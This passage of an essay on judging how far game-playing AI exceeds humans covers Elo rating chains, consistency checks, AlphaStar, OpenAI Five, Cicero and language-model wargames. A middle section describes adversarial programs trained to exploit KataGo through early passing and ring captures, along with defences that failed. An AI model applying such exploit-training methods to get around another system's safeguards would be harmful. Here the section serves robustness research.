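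If Morse's one-stone estimate is right and Shin needs two stones to break even with KataGo, a perfect player would be about 32 to 36 points better than Shin. By antti's table, that is about three stones, close to Go Seigen's estimate. This calculation assumes that the two gaps can be added, and it relies on a match that didn't establish whether Shin needs two stones or three. Morse was also describing a perfect player who doesn't know what mistakes KataGo tends to make. One who knew them could probably give a larger handicap, just as the chess programs gained a lot from modelling their opponents.

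Morse also thinks KataGo is stronger than people because its neural network judges positions far more accurately, not because it calculates further, as is commonly assumed. He thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games. But Shin, he says, may see two completely different lines that leave him ahead by 7 points and by 9, and be unable to tell which is which. De Groot had come to a similar view of chess grandmasters.

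Shin's forecast seems to suggest the opposite, because he gave himself less than a 10% chance if the game turned into a fight, where calculation matters most. But fights also produce many unsettled positions to judge, so they would favour KataGo even if both sides calculated equally well. Search and judgment are hard to separate in the program too, since Wu trained the network to predict the moves that its search had found. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move, so even if Shin calculated better in July, he might not against the same network with five hours on its clock.

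## Ratings, perfect play and worst-case opponents

Measuring the gap between KataGo and the best human would take a long time at three games a year, but programs can play each other thousands of times. The rating of a machine that people never beat therefore comes mostly from games against other programs. To link these ratings to human ratings, at least one of the programs must have played people, and those games are usually few or old.

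### A rating chain, link by link

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) worked out such a chain for KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using a public list of professional ratings on which the best human was then rated 3845.

1. ELF OpenGo, an open-source program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best human at least nine times in ten, which put it at 4245 or higher.
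2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, at 4395.
3. An early KataGo network was slightly stronger than that version when both searched 1,600 positions per move, so they gave it 4395 as well, at ELF's full 80,000 positions.
4. Cutting the early network's search from 80,000 positions to 1,600 costs it about 834 points. A 2022 network with no search at all won 27 of 3,200 games against the reduced version, which puts it another 823 points lower, at 2738.
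5. Searching 512 positions per move raises the 2022 network by 1,762 points, to 4500.

Only the first step involved human players. A 20–0 record is compatible with a true win rate of 83%, which would lower every later figure by more than 100 points. The other steps rely on thousands of games, but they assume that advantages add up from one program to the next.

Estimates of a machine's strength can vary widely depending on their starting point. Wang and colleagues also estimated the strength of a particular copy of AlphaZero, because other researchers had trained a program to beat it. This copy had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues linked it to human players through older programs whose strength on public servers was roughly known.

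| Link to human ratings | AlphaZero's implied rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi, searching 10,000 positions | 3813 | Almost the best player |
| Pachi, searching 100,000 positions | 3419 | About the top 100 |
| GnuGo | 3174 | About the top 300 |

A fourth chain, through AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, placed the program slightly above Lee. The table's estimates for the same program and settings differ by 639 points. Comparisons across the largest rating gaps are the least reliable. AlphaZero was 1,868 points above the weaker version of Pachi, a gap at which the Elo formula gives Pachi one win in about 47,000 games.

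Error bars on machine ratings usually leave out the uncertainty in comparing machines with humans. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) lists one KataGo network at 13,488.6, plus or minus 14.1. That rating is a precise comparison with other KataGo networks, but it doesn't mean that the program is nearly 10,000 points better than the best human.

### Why the chain pointed to a larger handicap

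Because of this kind of reasoning, some people who followed AI found Shin's two wins hard to believe. One participant in an online discussion soon after the match laid out the steps. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and a year later AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. In 2020, Wu thought KataGo was very likely much stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee, and probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo has kept improving since. One set of ratings put Shin about level with the AlphaGo that beat Lee, so KataGo should have been too strong to lose to him with a two-stone handicap.

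Wang and colleagues cite ratings of about 4500 for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 3739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. At Mori's rate of 215 Elo points per stone, that 761-point gap equals three and a half stones, before counting any of KataGo's improvement. If 50 times as much search adds 834 points, the 2022 KataGo network would reach about 5330 at some 25,600 positions per move, which is almost 1,500 points, or seven stones, above the best human.

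The comparisons with human players are as uncertain in this chain as in the other. AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee are compatible with anything from a 160-point rating deficit for AlphaGo to a 920-point lead. Lee also lacked Shin's ten years of training with strong programs.

But the most likely mistake is in converting Elo points into stones, because Mori's figure is probably too low for professionals. Near perfect play, a lead of a few points decides almost every game, so a huge gap in Elo can correspond to a small gap in points on the board. Shin's wins are therefore compatible with a rating gap of 1,000 points or more. The gap directly predicts only the result of an even game, and Shin himself thought an even game was hopeless.

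### When ratings do not add up

The Elo system also assumes that each player's strength is a single number, so that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. This can fail even when the players have a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The first two results correspond to leads of 35 and 14 Elo points, so adding them predicts that A leads C by 49 points and wins 57% of their games. A's actual win rate of 90% corresponds to a lead of 382 points. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes the general claim in its subtitle that real-world games are transitive but not additive.

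A cycle is worse because no order of the players is correct. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Someone who has seen only the first two results will rate A 294 Elo points above C and expect A to win 84% of their games, but A will win 30%. With all three results, Elo gives every player the same rating and predicts 50% for every game. This is why *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) concludes that Elo has no predictive power in games like rock-paper-scissors.

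*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) states exactly when Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates. Let L(A,B) be log(p/(1 − p)), where p is A's chance of beating B. Ratings fit perfectly only if, for every three players,

L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = 0

In Elo units, the 55–52–90 example gives 35 + 14 − 382 = −333, and the cycle gives 147 + 147 + 147 = 441. The same work proposes to fix this by giving each player, besides a rating, a short list of numbers that represents which opponents the player's style works well against. Fitting those numbers requires results between the players concerned, so they can't substitute for a missing match between a machine and a human.

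Ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. If nine copies of B join the cycle above, A meets mostly opponents it beats, so its rating rises and C's falls, although nobody plays differently. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* warns that such clones can quickly make Elo's predictions worse. Pools of game programs contain many near-copies, since each new version plays the versions before it.

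Violations occur in Go programs and even in human chess, and how common they are seems to depend on the level of play. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes research that models many real games as a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles at each skill level. There are many cycles at intermediate levels, few among beginners and fewer still among the best players. If this model is right, chains of very strong programs should be fairly reliable.

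Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, provide one check on whether rating differences add up across a chain of opponents. They matched Obscuro, their program for a chess variant, with a simplified version of itself and with an older program. Obscuro scored 81.9% against the simplified version, which scored 55.0% against the older program. Adding the rating differences implied by these scores predicts that Obscuro would score 84.7% against the older program, and it scored 85.1%. However, the same researchers built all three programs, and the difference in style between machines and people is much bigger than the difference among these programs.

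### Two machines that people can still beat

A machine that is better than every human but still loses some games is easier to measure. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on a public server. In Generals.io, two players move armies over a grid in half-second turns, see only the cells around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. Over two months in spring 2026, the agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won 70% of its games against humans in the highest rating band.

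To see how far ahead it was, Straka and colleagues recomputed everyone's Elo rating from all 173,776 ranked games of those months. After each game, a player's new rating is the old one plus K(y − e), where y is the result, e is the expected score and K is a constant that the organisers choose. A player expected to score 0.8 who loses drops 8 points if K is 10 and 32 if K is 40. A large K therefore makes a rating depend mostly on the last few games.

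| K | Games a rating mainly reflects | Agent's lead over the next player | Lower limit of the lead (95%) | Chance that someone else is rated as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 154 | +66 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 137 | −7 | 6% |
| 40 | 10 | 156 | −102 | 25% |

Changing K hardly affects the size of the lead, but it does affect how certain the lead is. The researchers estimated the last two columns by drawing days at random from the period, with repeats, and replaying the games 20,000 times. When K is 40, every rating fluctuates widely, and at least one of the 14,613 rivals is likely to be on a lucky run at any time. A machine can therefore lead a rating list by 156 points while there is still real doubt about whether it should be first.

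Head-to-head results are better evidence of who is stronger. The agent beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another top player by 32 to 18. Those scores correspond to leads of 180 and 100 Elo points. The first opponent played 256 games, all on public record, against a program that never changed, and evidently found no reliable way to beat it.

Extrapolating beyond the human range is harder. Straka and colleagues estimated the rating an opponent would need to win half of its games against the agent, using the site's own scale, on which the top humans reached 109. Using all the games against humans, they estimated 132, with a range of 120 to 151. Using only the games against opponents rated 90 or more, they estimated 123, with a range of 108 to 217. The second estimate doesn't depend on how the agent plays against weak players, but its range is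 so wide that the agent could be no better than the top human or much further ahead.

Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. The program keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, samples up to a few hundred of them, and searches for a mixture of moves that the opponent cannot easily exploit. At 3 minutes per game plus 2 seconds per move, it won 97 of 100 completed games against players rated between 1450 and 2006. It then beat the top-ranked human, rated 2318, 16 games to 4.

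The second match, against the top human, is much better evidence of Obscuro's strength than the first. A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so the hundred games in the first match could imply a rating anywhere from 2050 to 2610, depending on which opponents played most. The second match implies a lead of 241 points and a performance rating of 2559. It shows that Obscuro was better than that player at that speed, since the chance of such a result between equals is about 1 in 85. But because the match had only twenty games, the lead could be as small as 45 points or as large as 490.

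Zhang and Sandholm played Obscuro against itself with different amounts of thinking time. Each doubling between a sixteenth of a second and half a second per move added about 45 Elo points, while each doubling between 2 and 16 seconds added only about 16. The eight doublings from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds added about 240 points in total, the same as Obscuro's measured lead over the top human. If Elo differences in self-play mean the same thing as Elo differences against humans, which is uncertain, the match would have been about even had Obscuro used 1/256 of the thinking time.

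Hidden information also limits how often a perfect player can win. The player must vary its moves to avoid becoming predictable, so it will sometimes lose to an opponent who guesses right. An occasional loss to a weak player is therefore not always a sign of weakness. Zhang and Sandholm note that even a perfect player should sometimes lose to an opponent who moves at random, although Obscuro won all 1,000 such games they tried.

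### Estimating strength from the moves

Ratings use only the results of games. Estimating strength from the moves as well takes far fewer games. In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025) trained a model to place Go players in one of 11 rank groups, from ordinary club players to the strongest on the server. It picked the right group 80% of the time with 10 games per player and 92% with 20. In chess, with eight groups, 20 games per player gave the right group 86% of the time. With only one game per player, the Go estimate was within one group of the correct one 83% of the time.

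The model combines three kinds of information about each move. An existing network gives the move a general strength score. Other networks, which imitate human players, estimate how likely a player at each of several levels is to choose it. A strong program estimates how much the move worsens the player's position.

Guid and Bratko used that last measure to rank the chess champions, but it added almost nothing here. Accuracy on 10 games of Go was 79.6% with it and 79.8% without it. The imitation networks mattered much more. A network that imitates much weaker players distinguishes strong players from one another by how low a probability it assigns to their moves. Networks that imitate high-ranked players can barely do this, because strong players all choose moves that other strong players like.

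Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that surprise increases with the difference in intelligence, thus has some support within the range of human ranks. But the model works because people at every rank supplied labelled examples. Nobody can supply examples from players ranked several levels above the best human, so a program like KataGo would presumably be placed in the top group however strong it was. High surprise under a weak network can't justify ranking the program higher, because random moves are surprising too.

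### Testing against exact answers

A rating scale anchored to perfect play doesn't need human games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses one for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9-by-9, so the paper sets MoHex's rating at zero, and every other rating measures the distance from perfect play.

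Go is too large to solve exactly, except in special positions. Husna and Müller used endgame puzzles in which secure stones divide the board into small separate areas. An exact solver solves each area separately and combines the results. In every starting puzzle, White can win by half a point with perfect play but loses after a single mistake.

KataGo, searching 500 positions per move, played the winning side against the solver and won 90.8% of games. The games started from positions reached by playing out nine of the puzzles move by move, so many started close to the end and offered several winning moves. On the 22 original puzzles, most of which have only one or two correct moves, the same network found a correct move 74% of the time when searching 100 positions and 58% with no search. More search improved the results at first, then made them worse. In one puzzle, KataGo switched from a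 winning move to a losing one as it searched longer, and it never solved some of the others.

These results qualify Morse's view that KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, but they don't contradict it. The mistakes that Husna and Müller describe are typically small, such as taking a simple capture when another move is worth slightly more, and they matter only because the puzzles leave no margin for error. The results do weaken the argument that a program must be nearly perfect if its rivals can't beat it. Husna and Müller cite the board game Awari, whose two best programs were thought to play almost perfectly until researchers solved the game and found that the programs chose a correct move 82% and 87% of the time.

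The tests measure how far KataGo is from perfect play in one kind of position. No humans attempted the puzzles, so professionals would have to try them before we could learn anything about the gap between KataGo and people. Professionals might do relatively well, since the hardest puzzles come from a mathematical book on Go endgames and reward exact counting more than general judgment.

### Finding errors without knowing the answer

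Most domains have no exact solver, but a judge can still check whether a machine's answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

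Chess has several such relations. Swapping the colours and turning the board round cannot change who is winning, and neither can playing the only legal move. Fluri and colleagues ran 200,000 to 400,000 positions through each of four checks, using Leela Chess Zero with a search of 400 positions. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed.

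| Check | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Serious contradictions are rare, but a beginner could recognise them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Black played the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Looking for bad positions, instead of drawing positions at random, found up to nine times as many failures.

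The same method works outside games. Fluri and colleagues applied it to language models from 2023. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get worse in some later years, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a defendant who had committed more crimes.

If two scores should be equal but differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more, so a contradiction sets a minimum error. The checks set no maximum, because a machine can be consistently wrong. A program that rated every chess position as even would pass all four checks and play terribly. The checks can therefore show that a machine is imperfect even where no human knows the right answer, but not how far ahead of humans it is.

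### Opponents trained to beat one machine

All the opponents so far were trying to play well, but an opponent can also try only to beat one particular machine. A machine's exploitability is how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Nobody can compute that opponent in a game as large as Go, but any opponent's win rate against the machine gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

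Wang and colleagues trained opponents of this kind against KataGo. Their program learned only from games against frozen copies of KataGo, whereas KataGo learns by playing itself. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network without limit but had no access to its internals.

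The first attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, a player gets no credit for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones cannot avoid capture. KataGo typically estimated that it was about 135 points ahead when it was one move from losing by 86. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while doing so could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

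Repeating the training against the repaired KataGo exposed a much deeper weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, well above what it needs to beat any human. Even with ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

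The attacker is not a strong Go player, but a rating chain would put it above 5000, compared with 3845 for the best human. This is because it beats KataGo by more than 500 Elo points, and KataGo was already at 4500 with much less search. The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the attacker. The spinning top model suggests that cycles should be rare at this level, and they probably are among players who are all trying to play good Go.

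People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without computer help. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Others have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and other leading programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

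### Defences that failed

The ring looks easy to defend against, since a beginner can learn the danger from one explanation. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this and two other defences would hold against newly trained attackers.

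| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones it cannot safely recapture | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | A ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
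| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | A long ring, with many stones left open to capture | 512 | 81% |

In the nine-round defence, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other. After each round, KataGo could beat every attacker it had faced, but it still lost to new ones. The last attack in the table took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the version of KataGo it defeated. KataGo seems to have learned to handle each kind of ring separately, although a human would see them as nearly the same problem.

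For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer. They trained it to professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself can learn a faulty way of judging whether a group is safe, and its opponent will never exploit the fault because it has the same one.

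The defences did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched a lot, and much more training of this sort might make attacks require too much computing power to be practical. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable the KataGo of July 2026 was. Its latest major release supports transformer networks, which are stronger for the same amount of computing power. But if Tseng and colleagues are right about self-play, switching to transformers won't remove the weakness by itself.

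### Why average and worst-case strength differ

A rating is a kind of average over the opponents in a pool, while exploitability depends on the worst opponent possible. Suppose a machine scores 99% against each of 1,000 opponents, and someone then trains another that holds it to 4%. Its average score falls only to 98.9%, but its worst score falls to 4%. No number of games against the first 1,000 would have revealed this weakness, and improving against them might not fix it.

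Whether a machine's average or worst-case strength matters depends on the opponent. A professional playing an ordinary game against KataGo faces its average strength, while someone who can run a private copy, play it a million times and choose when to attack faces its worst case. Shin was in between, since he prepared specifically for KataGo but, according to Morse, didn't rely on its known blind spots.

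Comparing people and machines on worst-case strength is hard because nobody has trained an attacker against a person in the way the ring attacker was trained against KataGo. That attacker trained on about a million games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses. No one can play Shin a million times, or stop him from learning as he plays. He may have blind spots that such an attacker would find, but he would probably stop falling for a trick after seeing it once or twice.

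The two quantities would converge at perfect play, because in a game like Go a perfect player has no weakness to exploit. An exploit therefore measures the distance from perfection. By KataGo's own estimates, nine stones are worth more than 110 points, and the program that Pelrine beat lost all of that advantage. Morse's estimate that KataGo is within 14 points of perfect play can be right only for the kinds of positions that arise when both players are trying to play well.

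## Real-time, negotiation and war games with limits on the machine

Hand speed hardly matters in chess and Go, but in a fast video game a program can win because it acts faster and sees more of the map than any person can, whether or not it plans better. Researchers have therefore restricted the machine in such games, mostly to try to make the contest fair. Handicaps in chess and Go, such as a missing piece or an extra stone, instead bring the score closer to even.

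The games are also more open-ended than chess or Go.

| Game | What a player can choose at each step |
|---|---|
| Chess | About 35 legal moves |
| Go | About 250 legal moves |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the character |
| StarCraft II | About 10^26 actions |
| Diplomacy | A finite set of orders, plus any message to any other player |
| Free-form wargame | Anything a player can describe |

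*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the range for Dota 2, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the figure for StarCraft II. These counts depend on how programmers describe the game. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) quotes an estimate of 10^50 for StarCraft. Many of these actions are almost the same, such as sending a soldier to one spot or to the spot beside it, so the count greatly overstates how many serious options a player has.

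### AlphaStar in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command up to several hundred units. They do not take turns, and each player sees only what is near their own units. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it and where.

AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind, first beat professional players in December 2018. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* quotes DeepMind's claim of a 5–0 win over one of them, MaNa, "without any game restrictions". The program itself also had few restrictions. It read a list of units and their properties directly from the game (DeepMind, 2019) and could observe at once everything its units could see. According to Canaan and colleagues, the developers then made it move a camera around the map, as people do, and it lost a live match to MaNa. One loss is too little evidence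 to show that the camera caused it.

Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks this is mostly correct, but that the comparison is harder than it looks.

Later in 2019, DeepMind tested a new version under tighter limits, which it worked out with professional players and the game's publisher:

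- AlphaStar could carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds.
- It saw full details only of the area inside its camera view, and had to use an action to move the camera.
- It needed about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. It also chose in advance when to observe the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much some of these limits weakened the program. Without the camera restriction, a version that had only learned to imitate people won 96% of its games against a built-in computer opponent. With the restriction it won 87%, a drop of about 220 Elo points. They also trained agents under different limits on the action rate. Lowering the limit made the agents much weaker, but raising it also made them somewhat weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed to act faster may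 spend its training refining its control of individual units instead of learning a variety of strategies. These experiments used one map and much shorter training, so the full program might have responded differently.

The remaining dispute is about precision. A limit of 22 actions in five seconds still allows a burst of several within a fraction of a second, each executed exactly as intended. AlphaStar could also select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly. A reader discussing *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that some human manoeuvres are risky because clicking in the right place is hard. The same reader doubted that any set of limits would end the argument, because a critic could always find another physical difference.

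A professional player approved the conditions AlphaStar played under, and its peak action rates were substantially lower than those of humans. Speed alone had not been enough to win at StarCraft. Earlier programs had no such limits, and some carried out tens of thousands of actions per minute or saw the whole map at once, yet none could beat even strong casual players. The new limits probably removed most of AlphaStar's advantage in speed, but some of its advantage in precision remained, and nobody has measured how many rating points that was worth.

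### What AlphaStar's rating measured

AlphaStar played the restricted games anonymously on the official European server, against people who had agreed that they might face it. StarCraft II has three playable races with different units, and DeepMind trained a separate agent for each. The agents were rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, on average above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* notes that AlphaStar still could not beat the very best players.

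With the limits in place, AlphaStar lost often enough for its rating to be informative, and no one had to extrapolate beyond the human range. The server's model gives a player rated r the following chance of beating one rated s, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

Φ((r − s)/568)

The best of the three agents was 440 points above the worst, so its expected win rate against a player as strong as the worst was 78%. The choice of race alone made that much difference, although the final version played only 30 games with each race. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's developers, reports that the program's results against people closely followed the rating model used for this estimate.

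The anonymous games measured average strength, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it. An earlier round of games had to stop because people had begun to recognise the program. AlphaStar's training gives reason to expect that it could be exploited. DeepMind pitted the main agents against others trained only to find their weaknesses. Choi counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with win rates of at least 70% that included at least one of these attackers, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The small number among main agents is what the spinning top model predicts for strong players who are all trying to play well, and the large number involving attackers shows how much an attacker can disrupt a ranking.

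### OpenAI Five in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a building in the opposing base. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2, acted about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. It used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero.

OpenAI restricted the game more than it restricted the machine. Both sides could choose only from the 17 heroes that the program supported, out of 117 in the full game. This cut the number of possible pairings of two teams, with no hero appearing twice, from about 2.2 × 10^16 to about 4.9 million. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, not the neural network, set the order in which heroes bought items and acquired abilities.

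The program also had an advantage in information. It received only information that was available to its human opponents, but it received all of it at every step, whereas a person has to click on a unit to read its condition. Berner and colleagues do not believe this made the comparison significantly unfair. Canaan and colleagues cite critics who disagreed, including one who compared the program to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". The program's reaction time of 200 milliseconds was within the human range, but it seemed able to coordinate powerful abilities in ways people could not.

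In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It would have won 2–0 one time in four against an equal team, so this match alone was weak evidence that it was stronger. Over four days that month, OpenAI let the public play against the program, partly to find out whether unusual strategies could beat it consistently. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, which corresponds to a lead of about 890 Elo points over its average opponent. However, people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them before play began. Without those games, its score was 99.0% and its lead about 800 points.

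Canaan and colleagues report that 29 of the 3,193 teams won at least one game, and one team won ten in a row. That team was either far stronger than the others or had found something that worked against this program. Since people won only 42 games in all, at least 24 of the other 28 winning teams must have won exactly once. Few people found a reliable way to win, but the average team played only two or three games, and no one had months to study the program as Shin did with KataGo.

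These results show that OpenAI Five was better than nearly everyone at the restricted game, but not how it would have done with all 117 heroes. The restriction probably favoured the machine, by an unknown amount, because a larger choice would have let people use more of their knowledge and pick combinations the program had never practised against. With enough training, the program might also have found more to exploit in the larger game.

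### Cicero's tactics and its diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate privately, with no rule making them keep their promises, then give their orders simultaneously. The orders come from a finite list, but players can write whatever they like to each other, so the negotiation is open-ended.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combines a planning program that chooses moves with a language model that writes messages based on them. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. That ranking reflects negotiation and tactics together, and many people took it as evidence that Cicero was good at both.

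Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two skills. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that count towards victory, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This is strong evidence that Cicero doesn't need language to beat other copies of itself, though copies that gain little from talking may also be unusually hard to influence.

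Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people, who knew that at least one opponent was a machine. Cicero won 20, which they take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But each game had only two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. Cicero therefore held 99 of the 168 places and would have been expected to win 14 games if all players had been equally good. Each copy won about 20% of the time and each person about 6%. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided only about once in a hundred tries, so Cicero's superiority is probably real, but it is smaller than 20 wins in 24 games suggests.

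To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended orders before negotiations began. A message counted as persuasive if it suggested an order that the recipient had not planned but then gave.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

People persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did, although both tried to in about 8% of their messages. Distrust of machines may explain part of the difference. Players thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, even though Cicero broke its promises less often, according to the researchers' software. Players became fairly good at telling which opponents were machines as the games went on. A person who sent the same messages under the same suspicion might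 not have been much more persuasive than Cicero.

The results still support the conclusion that Cicero won more through tactics than through negotiation. A firmer test would have a silent Cicero play against people who could talk to one another. If they allied against it, Cicero might need its messages, at least to prevent such alliances.

### Language models in free-form wargames

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Cicero each played one game, whereas a general-purpose language model can attempt any game that can be described in words. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists one such agent for StarCraft II, SwarmBrain. However, no public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a language-model agent against ranked human players of StarCraft II, Dota 2 or Diplomacy under conditions as controlled as AlphaStar's. More recent work on language models has included wargames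 in which players write down what they would do in a crisis.

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and classifies them partly by how much creativity the games allowed players and umpires. It argues that language models are rapidly approaching expert human ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. Testing this forecast would require some way to tell which of two plans was better.

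Most comparisons between people and models don't measure how much stronger one is than the other. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave human experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups' choices agreed considerably overall but differed significantly on some individual actions. This shows how closely the models resembled the experts, but it can't distinguish a much better planner from a much worse one, because both would disagree with the experts. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

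A single game is not enough to tell how a model plays. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, a 2024 experiment, examines how much a model's written decisions vary, which is harder to score than a choice from a list. Human players also vary, partly because of their backgrounds and their physical and mental state on the day, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article adds that games push players to act more than they would in reality, and concludes that even a well-funded programme could not run enough human games to account for everything.

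Newer projects have had other aims. In *Shall we play a game?*, the strategy scholar Payne (2026) studied how leading language models handled nuclear crises between fictional states, and called the results sobering. A reply in War on the Rocks argued that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in conflict. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes games that began in April 2025, in which people played with or against characters simulated by language models. The games were meant to study how people and AI could work together in intelligence analysis. None of this work estimates how much better or worse the models plan than experts do.

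### The umpire's judgment

StarCraft II's software computes the result of any action, however surprising. In a free-form wargame, a human umpire usually has to decide whether an unforeseen action succeeds, so the score depends on how well the umpire understands both players' plans.

Suppose a human player proposes a familiar blockade that would work half the time, and the umpire judges its chances correctly. A machine proposes an unfamiliar financial measure that would work 80% of the time, but the umpire gives it 30%. If dice decide the outcome using the umpire's estimates, the human's plan will succeed more often, and the better planner will look worse. The error can also favour the machine. If the machine describes a plan fluently, the umpire may give it a 70% chance when it would work only 20% of the time.

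Like the 11th-century judge assessing an air conditioner, an umpire may not understand why a machine's plan would work, and the umpire can't test it by carrying it out. Running more games with the same umpire would reduce random error but wouldn't correct the umpire's misjudgments. Using several umpires who don't know which plans came from the machine would help, because their disagreements would reveal some of the uncertainty, but they could still share misconceptions. A language model umpire would make rulings cheaper but might share blind spots with a language model player.

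Organisers can reduce the umpire's influence by fixing a list of actions and their effects in advance. This makes scores easier to compare, but the game no longer tests whether a player can think of something its designers hadn't.

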